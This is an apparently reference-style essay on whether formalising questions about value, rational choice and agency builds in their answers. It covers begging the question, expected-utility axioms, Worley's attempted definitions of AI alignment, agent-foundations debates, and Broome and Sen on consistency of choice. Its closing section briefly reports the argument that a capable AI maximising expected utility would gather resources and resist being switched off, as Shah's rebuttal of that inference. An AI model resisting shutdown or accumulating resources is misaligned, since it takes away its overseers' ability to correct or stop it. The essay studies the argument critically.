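# Whether formalising questions about value and agency builds in their answers

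## What does it mean for a problem statement to contain its answer?

Formalising a question or concept means replacing it with a mathematical one meant to stand for it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this "explication" when it aims to improve on a vague concept. Economists and philosophers have formalised questions about what is good, what it is rational to choose and what counts as an agent, and they have got definite answers, some of them theorems. Critics reply that the theorists often settled the answer earlier, when they chose what the symbols stand for, which axioms hold and which options can be stated.

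Take a small case. Ana promised a dying friend that she would look after his garden. She could now do slightly more good by giving those hours to a food bank. Ana thinks she should keep her promise, though she does not claim that keeping it has the better outcome. In her view, comparing outcomes does not settle what she ought to do. A colleague offers to make the problem precise: list the possible outcomes, give each a number for how good it is, and choose the act that leads to the highest number. Then he asks her which outcome is best. Ana can answer honestly, and once she does she has lost the argument, because a ranking of outcomes is all she gets to contribute. (The philosopher Philippa Foot doubted that there is any such ranking to report, an objection that belongs to a later section.)

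The colleague can reply by listing the outcomes as "garden tended, promise kept" and "food bank staffed, promise broken", so that the broken promise itself lowers the number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary decision theorists let a consequence include any fact about the situation that matters to the person choosing. Deciding which differences make two outcomes distinct is called outcome individuation. Here it determines whether Ana's promise enters the problem at all. She may still object that her view was never about the value of outcomes, however finely the colleague describes them.

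Logic textbooks use the term "complex question" for a question that makes people concede something whichever way they answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of asking someone whether they are still a member of the Ku Klux Klan and allowing only yes or no. Some logicians say this is not a fallacy because asking a question is not making an argument. A formal problem, such as a list of outcomes with numbers attached, is not an argument either. But when someone uses the result to tell Ana what to do, the colleague's choices in setting up the problem become premises, and she can ask what reason she has to accept each one.

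### Begging the question

The conclusion of every valid argument follows from its premises, so a formalisation must do more than entail its answer to count as containing it. Peter van Inwagen tells a story about the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who, when accused of circular reasoning, replied that he seemed to stand accused of affirming the antecedent, which is the valid inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". In *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, Fischer and Pendergraft (2013) defend a well-known argument that free will and determinism are incompatible. They accept Chisholm's point that in any good deductive argument the conclusion is in some sense already present in the premises.

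The charge that a problem statement contains its answer must mean more than that the statement entails the answer. Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, considers a definition of circularity defective if it makes all valid arguments circular. He distinguishes having evidence that supports a claim from holding a justified belief in it. In his example, someone with poor mathematical skills can have good reason to believe the basic axioms of arithmetic without having a justified belief about Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof can therefore teach people something even though it adds nothing logically to the axioms.

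Compare two short arguments, the first of them Sgaravatti's and the second adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- If Jane left early, the keys are under the mat. The keys are not under the mat. So Jane did not leave early.
- Capital punishment is murder. Murder is wrong. So capital punishment is wrong.

Both arguments are valid, but only the second begs the question, meaning that it relies on a premise that someone who doubts the conclusion has no independent reason to accept. Someone who believes that Jane left early can look under the mat, and what she finds there gives her a reason to change her mind. An opponent of the second argument agrees that murder is wrong but thinks that some executions are justified killings. She has no reason to class those executions as murder unless she first accepts that they are wrong.

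Whether an argument has the fault can therefore depend on who is listening and what they know. On Sgaravatti's own account, an argument is circular for a person with given evidence if she needs a justified belief in the conclusion to have justified beliefs in the premises. "The Bible says that God exists, everything the Bible says is true, so God exists" is circular for most people, who would have no ground for the second premise without the conclusion. It would not be circular for someone with separate evidence that the Bible is accurate. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, describes an "objective" approach that starts from the epistemic relations between the propositions themselves rather than from a particular person's evidence.

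For Fischer and Pendergraft, an argument begs the question when the person making it has no reason to accept the crucial premise apart from already accepting the conclusion. They distinguish this from begging the question against a particular audience, and G. E. Moore's proof of an external world does only the second. Moore held up his hands, observed that here were two hands, and concluded that there is an external world. He had a reason for his premise, since he could see and feel his hands, so he did not beg the question by this test. But a sceptic who suspects that we are brains in vats would expect to see and feel exactly the same things. Fischer and Pendergraft allow that one could tighten the test by demanding a reason that also counts against the rival possibility, and Moore fails the tighter test.

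Complaints about formalisation mostly resemble the sceptic's. The theorist usually has reasons she finds satisfying, but the objector wants a reason that would persuade someone who doubts the result. The fact that the answer follows validly from the axioms neither answers the objection nor establishes it. The dispute is over whether anyone can offer an independent reason for the contested premise. Fischer and Pendergraft are surely right that such a reason need not be decisive. It only has to make the premise plausible.

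### Four ways to build in an answer

An answer can get into a formal problem by different routes. The following division is this reference's own, for use in the later sections.

- The rival answer cannot be expressed. If utilities must be ordinary real numbers, a believer who holds that eternal life is infinitely valuable has no number to write down.
- An axiom denies the rival answer. A person may think that two careers cannot be compared, but if one of the axioms of rationality is that every two options are comparable, she counts as irrational from the start.
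- A bridge assumption, the claim that a formal term stands for a particular informal concept, equates the term with something in dispute. A theorem about "utility" is a theorem about well-being only if utility is well-being.
- A free parameter settles the result. Two walkers can agree on the method and the weather forecast and still get opposite advice about an umbrella, because they put different numbers on getting wet.

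The bridge assumption is the easiest to miss because it is contained in the meaning of an ordinary word, "utility". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* lists three readings of the word. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick meant pleasure or happiness, contemporary decision theorists usually mean the agent's preferences, and John Broome means objective betterness. The mathematics is compatible with all three readings, but they differ greatly. A father may prefer dying to letting his child die, so his own death has the higher utility on the preference reading, but it doesn't follow that dying would make him happier.

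### Preferences, utilities and lotteries

Most of the disputes in later sections involve the same few formal tools. The first is a preference relation, a record of which options an agent prefers to others and which it is indifferent between. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as preferable as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. A utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

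If numbers are only meant to rank options, any numbers in the right order will do, and averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles. One gives even chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and the other gives even chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four options stays the same, but the second average becomes 5 and the second gamble looks better.

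To get numbers that one can average, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, looked at preferences between lotteries. A lottery L = {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ} gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until she is indifferent. Suppose that happens when Cardiff has a probability of 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, the lottery has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, and since she is indifferent, u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok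 is at 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 1 = 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The two scales differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The same arithmetic applies to the umbrella example, where the chance of rain is 0.6. The first walker assigns 10 to staying dry without an umbrella to carry, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but assigns them 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to him and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, so he should leave it. A defender of the theory will say that the numbers are not arbitrary, because they reflect a difference between the two walkers' preferences. The first would go without an umbrella only if she had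 at least an even chance of staying dry, while the second would accept one chance in three, and the actual chance is 0.4. That defence works only if the numbers come from the walkers' own preferences rather than from a theorist.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the example the holidaymaker valued lotteries by their expected utility because the calculation assumed that she did. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they are:

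- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L₁ and L₂, L₁ ≽ L₂ or L₂ ≽ L₁.
- Transitivity: her comparisons line up. If L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then L₁ ≽ L₃.
- Continuity: for anything ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. If L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, there is a probability p such that L₂ ∼ {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p}.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, does not change it. For 0 < p ≤ 1, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}.

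If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. A proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity is called a representation theorem.

The holiday example already contains the idea of the proof. Suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. Let u(x) be the chance of the best in that lottery. By independence, swapping x for its matching lottery inside any larger lottery doesn't change how the agent ranks the whole. After every prize is swapped, each lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that chance is p₁u(x₁)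 + … + pₙu(xₙ). The agent prefers a bigger chance of the best, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

One step in the proof comes from the notation, which treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. A gambler who enjoys a second spin of the wheel cannot express that preference unless the outcomes include the number of spins. What can be expressed also depends on where the formalism starts. If it starts with a real-valued utility function, a believer in infinite value cannot express her view, whereas if it starts with preferences, she can, but she violates continuity. Suppose she must choose between a long happy life for certain and a lottery between eternal life and a short happy one. She prefers the lottery if it gives any chance of eternal life, however small, and the long life if it gives none,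 so no probability makes her indifferent.

The theorem does not show that anyone ought to maximise expected utility. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* breaks the usual argument for that claim into three steps: impose axioms on preferences, argue that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and prove that preferences satisfying them can be represented by expected utility. Only the third step is mathematics. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, so a person who refuses to rank them that way must reject at least one axiom. Whether the argument begs the question against her depends on the case made for the axioms in the second step.

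Two defences of transitivity show how much the second step can vary. The first is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she should be willing to swap it for B, then B for C, and then to pay a little to get A back. She ends up with A again, but with less money. This argument gives a doubter a reason to accept transitivity without mentioning expected utility, though the doubter can still question whether an agent's preferences commit her to each trade. The second defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Broome, is that transitivity is part of what "better" means. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks different features may matter in different comparisons (speed between two cars, safety between the next two). For someone with that view, Broome's premise is close to the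 claim in dispute.

Whether completeness is plausible depends largely on a bridge assumption about what preferences are. Some economists take preferences to be just choices or dispositions to choose. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, because a person who faces two options has to end up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable. It is then doubtful that everyone must have a view on whether two more people learning to read is better than two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers think that rationality does not require one.

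The theorem also does not settle what the numbers measure. Realists think that utility corresponds to something in the agent, such as the strength of her desires. Formalists think that it is only a convenient summary of her preferences. Even a realist needs a further assumption to compare one person's numbers with another's. Two people may both rank Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and both be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The same utility function then fits both, though one may love Cardiff and the other merely dislike it least. Even their preferences over every possible lottery would not reveal this difference, so anyone who wants to add their utilities together needs some other basis for putting them on a common scale.

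## How did the charge arise in research on the foundations of agency?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have made some of the most determined attempts to turn questions about value and agency into mathematics. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the method in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers start with a vague question, someone finds a mathematical version of it, and engineers build something that uses the mathematics. He wanted to develop "Friendly AI" this way, meaning an AI that could end suffering, would leave room for moral progress and would stay beneficent while rewriting its own algorithms. Researchers now call much of this work agent foundations. The AI Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page lists some of its questions, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large for it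 to consider in full.

Muehlhauser's main example is causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought that only experiments could show it. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that data without experiments are sometimes enough. Suppose that rain and a garden sprinkler are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with wet grass. If the wet grass caused both, or if rain wet the grass and the wet grass set off the sprinkler, then rain and sprinkler would be correlated too. They are not, so the causes must run from rain and sprinkler to the grass. The inference assumes no hidden common causes and no influences that happen to cancel out. But anyone who doubts the result can test it by turning on the sprinkler and checking whether the grass gets wet, which makes causation an unusually good case for the method.

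Muehlhauser's other examples are less clear-cut. One is Solomonoff induction, a formula for predicting a sequence. It uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Muehlhauser reports that some sophisticated thinkers thought it had solved the problem of induction, and says they were wrong for subtle reasons he does not explain. One well-known difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone has to choose a language before the formula gives any answer.

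Muehlhauser also mentions Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. On this idea, two players who know they reason alike should cooperate, even where each could gain by betraying the other, because they can expect to make the same choice. Patrick LaVictoire and others at MIRI's workshops, and Moshe Tennenholtz before them, turned this into theorems about programs that can read each other's code. Muehlhauser says only that this translation into mathematics "seems" to have mostly succeeded. People can't read each other's reasoning as these programs read code, so applying the theorems to people requires a further assumption.

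He hedges because people seem "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. He thinks that leaving something out could be fatal with a self-improving AI. He adds that researchers had published toy versions of problems about self-modification to gain insight, and did not claim to have solved the philosophical problems. So MIRI had already conceded part of the charge, since a rival answer may depend on what the mathematics leaves out.

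### Worley's five statements

In 2018 G Gordon Worley III tried to state mathematically what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with human values. He thought earlier attempts were too imprecise, applied only to particular kinds of machine learning, or made strong assumptions about human preferences. He gave five statements, dropping an assumption each time. In all of them A is the AI, H is humanity treated as a single agent, and X is a set of choices. The statements are easier to test if H is one person.

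He first rejected two simpler ideas. One was that the AI should have the human's utility function, U_A = U_H. But humanity may not have consistent preferences, and an AI will probably care about some things people are indifferent to, such as details of its own implementation. The other was that the AI should value everything at least as much as the human does, U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for every x. But two agents' utilities have no common zero or unit, so they can't be compared this way. Even if they could, the condition would be too weak. If a human assigns 2 to one option and 1 to another, an AI that assigns them 10 and 11 meets the condition but prefers the wrong one.

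Worley concluded that only the order of the options should matter:

- Statement 1: A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X, U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, if the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the AI. Worley also gave three conditions in prose: the AI should prefer whichever option the human prefers, it may prefer either if the human has no preference, and it must never prefer the option the human likes less. The formula guarantees only the third condition.

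Suppose a person wants a hospital to stay open and doesn't care whether the AI's servers use water or air for cooling. The table compares two AIs under Statement 1 and under a version with strict preference, in which U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y).

| Option | Person | Indifferent AI | AI that likes water cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital open, water cooling | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hospital open, air cooling | 1 | 0 | 2 |
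| Hospital closed, air cooling | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Statement 1 | | passes | fails |
| Strict version | | fails | passes |

The indifferent AI assigns 0 to every option. Since 0 ≤ 0 whatever a person prefers, it counts as aligned with everyone, even though it has no preference between closing the hospital and keeping it open.

The second AI agrees with the person about the hospital but fails Statement 1 because it prefers one kind of cooling to the other. She ranks the two equally, so each is at least as good as the other for her, and Statement 1 requires the same of the AI. It must therefore be indifferent wherever she is. Yet Worley had rejected U_A = U_H partly because an AI would have harmless preferences like this one.

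The strict version fixes both faults. It excludes the indifferent AI, because the person prefers an open hospital and the AI does not, and it leaves the AI unconstrained where she is indifferent. It is also equivalent to Statement 1 with A and H swapped, meaning that if the AI ranks y at least as high as x, so does the human. Worley's formula allows the AI to draw fewer distinctions than the person but never more, while he describes the opposite in prose.

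The two walkers in the umbrella example rank the outcomes alike, so even the strict version counts an AI with the second walker's utilities as aligned with the first. Yet that AI would leave the first walker's umbrella at home. Ruling this out requires X to include gambles as well as outcomes.

### What Worley removed and what he added

Worley thought that Statement 1 assumes too much, because real people's preferences are often incomplete or inconsistent, and an AI with limited computing power can only approximate rationality. (Whether a rational agent must have a utility function at all is the subject of the next section.) He therefore replaced the utility functions with bare preference relations:

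- Statement 2: A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X, y ≽ x for H implies y ≽ x for A.

The indifferent AI passes this as well. Requiring the AI to match all of a person's strict preferences would fix that, but the AI would then have to copy any inconsistencies in them. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. The AI would need the same circular preferences, which would leave it open to a money pump. An AI with a utility function can't have circular preferences, so it couldn't be aligned with her at all. Worley no longer assumes that people are consistent, but someone still has to decide whether an aligned AI should copy their inconsistencies.

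The next question was what X contains. In textbook problems it is a short list, such as "cooperate" and "defect". In general, though, people have preferences over actions, beliefs and outcomes, and these are different kinds of thing. Worley put them on a par by letting X consist of the objects of conscious experience, roughly thoughts, which he called noemata. The remaining statements, without his notation, are:

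- Statement 3: whenever H weakly prefers one thought to another, so does A.
- Statement 4: whenever A's model of H weakly prefers one thought to another, so does A.
- Statement 5: Statement 4 holds, and whenever H's model of A weakly prefers one thought to another, so does H.

Statement 4 drops the assumption that the human and the AI have the same thoughts. Worley argued that thoughts are private, so the AI can only work with a model of the human's thoughts. He saw that an AI could then satisfy the statement with a crude model. If it represents her as thinking only about breakfast, it only has to agree with her about breakfast. She would also have no way to check whether it shared her values. Statement 5 adds the second condition so that the human knows enough about the AI to believe that it does.

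If the AI and the human each have an accurate model of the other, the AI must weakly prefer whatever the human weakly prefers, and vice versa, so their preferences must be exactly the same. This finally excludes the indifferent AI, but it also excludes the one that likes water cooling. Worley's fifth statement thus almost returns to the identity he had rejected at the start. Statement 3 requires agreement in only one direction, so Worley was also wrong to call it the special case of Statement 5 in which the two minds know each other's thoughts.

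Worley's notation for Statement 4 literally builds the answer into the problem. He defined the AI's model of the human's preferences as a subset of the AI's own preferences. The AI therefore automatically has every preference it attributes to the human, and every AI counts as aligned. He can't have meant this, since he went on to worry about AIs that pass by modelling people badly.

The new premises matter more than the slips. Worley asserted that any AI worthy of the name will be conscious, and that every thought is also a value, with a place in a preference ordering. He also assumed that one can combine the thoughts of all humanity, though he admitted that working out how would probably require solving many fundamental questions in ethics. Someone who thinks a machine could be generally intelligent without experiencing anything has no independent reason to accept the first premise. In another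 post, Worley defined consciousness so broadly that everything has some degree of it. That definition makes the premise easy to grant, but the doubter can reply that she meant something else by consciousness.

Worley regarded each of his statements as a special case of a later one, so he thought work on the simpler versions would still be useful. But an unconscious machine that maximises a utility function falls under Statement 1 and not under Statement 5, and such a machine could be dangerous. He replaced assumptions that decision theorists make, and that most people can at least understand, with assumptions that many decision theorists would reject.

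Worley did not ask anyone to abandon the existing research, and he warned that his own approach might attract people unprepared for the care that the subject demands. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2018) argued that pursuing a research programme that will fail is worse than ignoring one that would have worked. He concluded that researchers should make few philosophical assumptions and choose them to reduce the first kind of error. That rule is sensible under uncertainty, but a doubter may still have no reason to accept a cautious assumption.

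Two years later, Worley (2020) made a more concrete proposal in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*. He guessed that valence, roughly how good or bad an experience feels, captures human values, and that minimising prediction error is a good model of valence. In the comments, Charlie Steiner agreed that the brain plausibly computes a single quantity for rating decisions and predictions, but denied that people mean this quantity by "values", a word he grouped with "taste" and "intention". Steiner was rejecting a bridge assumption, so no discovery about prediction error would answer him by itself. Rohin Shah doubted that anyone needs a theory of values to build an aligned AI. He said that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet he considers them more or less aligned with him.

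Academics working on alignment have since taken up a version of Worley's original complaint. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that defining values by preferences is the dominant approach in both theory and practice, and that researchers often assume it without saying so when they write about "reward" or "utility".

### Mathematics first or philosophy first?

In 2019 Chris Leong recast the complaint as an objection to the order in which researchers work. He thought that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere started with the mathematics and hoped it would clear up their confusions. He wanted them to examine their philosophical assumptions first, because an elegant formalism can keep the people who made it from noticing what they assumed.

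Vladimir Nesov replied that this misunderstands how agent foundations researchers use mathematics. Their work looks formal, but they aren't working within an established system with settled rules. People can sketch ideas in mathematics, as physicists and economists often do, and a rough model can serve the same purpose as a rough description in words. Leong accepted that but worried about confirmation bias, because someone who stumbles on a mathematical model easily stops asking whether it makes sense from first principles.

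Worley's post supports both Nesov and Leong. In Nesov's favour, Worley treated his formulas as sketches and discarded four, usually because he noticed that they failed to capture something he cared about. It also takes only two lines of algebra to show that Statement 1 contradicts the prose beside it, and a purely verbal definition might have hidden the mistake for much longer. But Worley spent his effort on what X should contain and carried the faulty "at least as high" condition through all five versions. A sketch only helps if someone checks it against the idea it was meant to capture, and Leong is right that people are bad at checking their own work this way.

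### Neither mathematics nor science

The argument has continued, though researchers now say more about what kind of work they think they are doing. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, whereas mathematicians need not ask whether their axioms match anything in the world. But his methods are almost entirely mathematical, whereas scientists look for theories that fit observations. He and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, and the critics say theorists settle their answers at this stage.

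Altair found it hard even to think of an experiment that would help him. He wrote in August 2025 that powerful agents did not yet exist, and that the AI models of the time did not display what he wanted to understand. He thought that researchers already had enough information about agents but did not understand it well enough. He compared this with the theory of computation, where once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could answer important questions about it without going back to check against the world.

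Commenters questioned the comparison. Two pointed out that Alan Turing devised his theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers as Altair had said. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. More seriously, an anonymous critic objected that computation may be unusual in having such a neat formal theory, and that people remember the elegant ideas that turned out to be useful and forget the many that didn't. Classing agency with computation, on this view, assumes that agency will formalise equally well. Another commenter answered with a list of concepts that came from thinking rather than experiment, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Galileo's instantaneous velocity. The critic replied that scientists had then tested and corrected those ideas.

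Altair said that his critic had read too much into his remarks about experiments. He constantly asks whether his assumptions match reality, and he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he had no such theory, so there was nothing yet to test. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he has lost touch with the world, but a weaker answer to the charge of begging the question. A theory might correctly predict the behaviour of everything it counts as an agent, and people could still disagree about whether it counts the right things.

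Others in the field disagree about what a theory of agents will look like. Mateusz Bagiński thought it might resemble the theory of computation, or the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things and have to observe or simulate the rest. Richard Ngo had once criticised people who reason about intelligence by analogy with physics, but he wrote under Altair's post that he had changed his mind dramatically, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. A reply that November, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, concluded from the discussion that the nature of agent foundations "isn't well settled". *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* sets out its author's personal philosophy of science and applies it to the author's own assumptions about what would make the transition to advanced AI go well.

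Altair is fairly sure that there are natural concepts to find in this area, such as that of a powerful optimiser that does not keep making itself more powerful. One commenter, Kaarel, thought the problem begins before anyone chooses a definition. Kaarel replied that "thinking-studies" is already a rich field, which includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Wittgenstein on language, and that it will keep growing new branches. On this view there will be no final theory, and anyone who asks what a "theory of agents" will be like has already half-assumed a wrong answer.

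## Does describing an agent by a utility function assume anything about it?

Researchers in agent foundations disagree about what a theory of agents will look like, but many start by describing an agent as something that maximises expected utility. Economists have used this description for much longer. How much it assumes about an agent depends on what the theorist counts as an outcome.

Describing an agent by a utility function assumes something about it only if the theorist restricts which differences between outcomes count. If outcomes can differ in any respect, including what the agent did earlier and what it turned down, some utility function fits any behaviour, so calling something a utility maximiser tells us nothing about it. If the theorist rules some distinctions out, so that an apple is just an apple however someone came by it, the description can be false. A theorist who wants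 to predict what people do is then making a testable claim about what they care about. One who wants to call them irrational is making a claim about what is worth caring about, and Ana, who thinks she should keep her promise about the garden, could reject that claim without being confused.

### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a utility function that fits any agent, and said that others had found it before him. Let h be everything that has happened to the agent so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Then:

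U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 if it would not.

A robot could be programmed to twitch on the floor in a fixed sequence with no pattern. If U gives one point for each action that matches the program, this robot scores 10 over ten steps, and a robot that made one different twitch would score 9 at most. The first robot therefore maximises U, and a person or a chess program would likewise maximise a U based on their own behaviour. U needs a small change when an agent's behaviour affects how long it keeps acting. If the robot's tenth action is to switch itself off, a robot that skipped that action would lose one point but could then earn many more. U must therefore give no points after the first departure from what the original robot would do.

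Shah responded to the concern that this makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem empty by arguing that most of their axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can always satisfy by ranking whatever history the agent brought about above the others.

When choices involve chance, the theorem lets us describe someone's preferences more briefly. Ten outcomes form only 45 pairs, but there are infinitely many lotteries over them, so we couldn't list all her choices between lotteries. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, ten numbers are enough to work out all these choices. The trivial function doesn't shorten the description, because nobody can write it down without already knowing everything the agent would do. One commenter calls it the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints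 a target around the bullet holes.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome had examined the same problem in "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993). Hume thought that reason cannot tell anyone what to want. Many of his followers are what Broome calls moderate. They agree with Hume about single preferences but think that reason requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome doubted that anyone could hold both views.

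His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences go round in a circle:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

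Maurice can reply that "home" stands for two different things here. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. If we write these as H(Rome) and H(mountains), the circle disappears:

H(Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H(mountains).

The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent these preferences. Maurice seems to be right about himself, but anyone else could draw the same kind of distinction. Someone whose choices cycle among vanilla, strawberry and chocolate for no reason can treat vanilla when strawberry was on offer and vanilla when chocolate was on offer as different options. If we always allow this, no pattern of choices between pairs can violate transitivity.

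Broome concluded that the rule needs a limit on which distinctions count, and proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may well be such a difference, but the mere presence of chocolate on the menu is not. Rationality then constrains what people want, at least by requiring them to be indifferent between some things. The moderate Humean cannot accept this requirement, but without it her demand for consistency rules out no pattern of preferences.

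The Humean might let Maurice decide, and distinguish the two ways of staying at home only if he prefers one to the other. But nobody can offer him that choice. He stays at home having turned down Rome only if the choice was between home and Rome, so H(Rome) and H(mountains) are never options in the same choice. Transitivity requires him to prefer H(Rome) to H(mountains), but nothing he does could show whether he complies. The philosopher James Dreier suggested in 1996 that we ask him. If Maurice says he sees no difference between the two, he is inconsistent by his own standards. That seems a fair answer on behalf of the Humean, but it makes consistency depend on what people sincerely report rather than on how they behave.

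### Sen's fruit basket

Economists often prefer to work with behaviour alone, but Amartya Sen argued in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993) that behaviour alone cannot be inconsistent. He was criticising a family of conditions that many economists took to be part of rationality. One of them requires that if you choose an option from a menu, you still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Anyone who always picks the option with the highest utility will satisfy this condition, provided there are no ties and each option has the same utility on every menu.

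Sen described a dinner guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She takes nothing, because she does not want to deprive someone else of the last apple. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. Her politeness violates the condition, because she rejects an option that she would have chosen from a larger menu.

In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would decline if the acquaintance offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He changes his mind because he learns something about his host from the extra option, not because of manners.

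A theorist can preserve the condition by redescribing the options as "taking the last apple" or "tea with someone who keeps cocaine". To do this he has to know about table manners, or about what the guest believes, and he can't learn either from the choices alone. If he redescribes the options whenever the condition fails, no choices can violate it. Sen concluded that there is no such thing as purely internal consistency of choice. Choices, unlike statements, can't contradict each other by themselves, and are consistent or inconsistent only given what the chooser is trying to do.

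Broome and Sen agree that the formal conditions are not enough on their own, but they draw different conclusions. Broome keeps transitivity as a requirement of reason and adds substantive claims about which differences matter. Sen thinks a condition on choices alone is not a requirement of reason. Neither shows that economists should stop using utility functions. A supermarket can safely assume that its customers don't care how many apples are left, and it can change the model if sales figures show that they do. The model becomes a problem when someone uses it to call the dinner guest irrational.

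### Coherence arguments and goals

Researchers who worry about advanced AI want to predict the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet. Until recently, they could neither ask such machines what they care about nor observe their choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued that we can still predict something about them. He starts with a money pump, in which someone with circular preferences among pizza toppings makes three swaps, pays a penny, and ends up with the slice he started with. According to Yudkowsky, a large family of "coherence theorems" generalises this by showing that anyone whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility must be giving up something he wants. He argues that a very capable agent would not do that, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser.

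Shah accepted that we should not expect to catch a much more intelligent agent making such mistakes. He objected to the further inference that an agent will gather resources and resist being switched off because it maximises expected utility. The twitching robot also maximises expected utility, and it does neither. The well-known worries concern agents that pursue goals, and the theorems do not imply that an intelligent agent will pursue goals. Shah thought that people might well build goal-directed machines for other reasons, which he discussed separately, so he was not arguing that AI is safe.

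The pizza eater can use the trivial function too, by claiming that he wants exactly this sequence of swaps. Yudkowsky's argument works against him only if we assume that he cares about pizzas and pennies, and not about the order in which they change hands. This is an assumption about which outcomes count as different. It is obviously true of nearly everyone who buys pizza, so the argument does not beg the question against them, but that does not settle whether it is true of a future machine.

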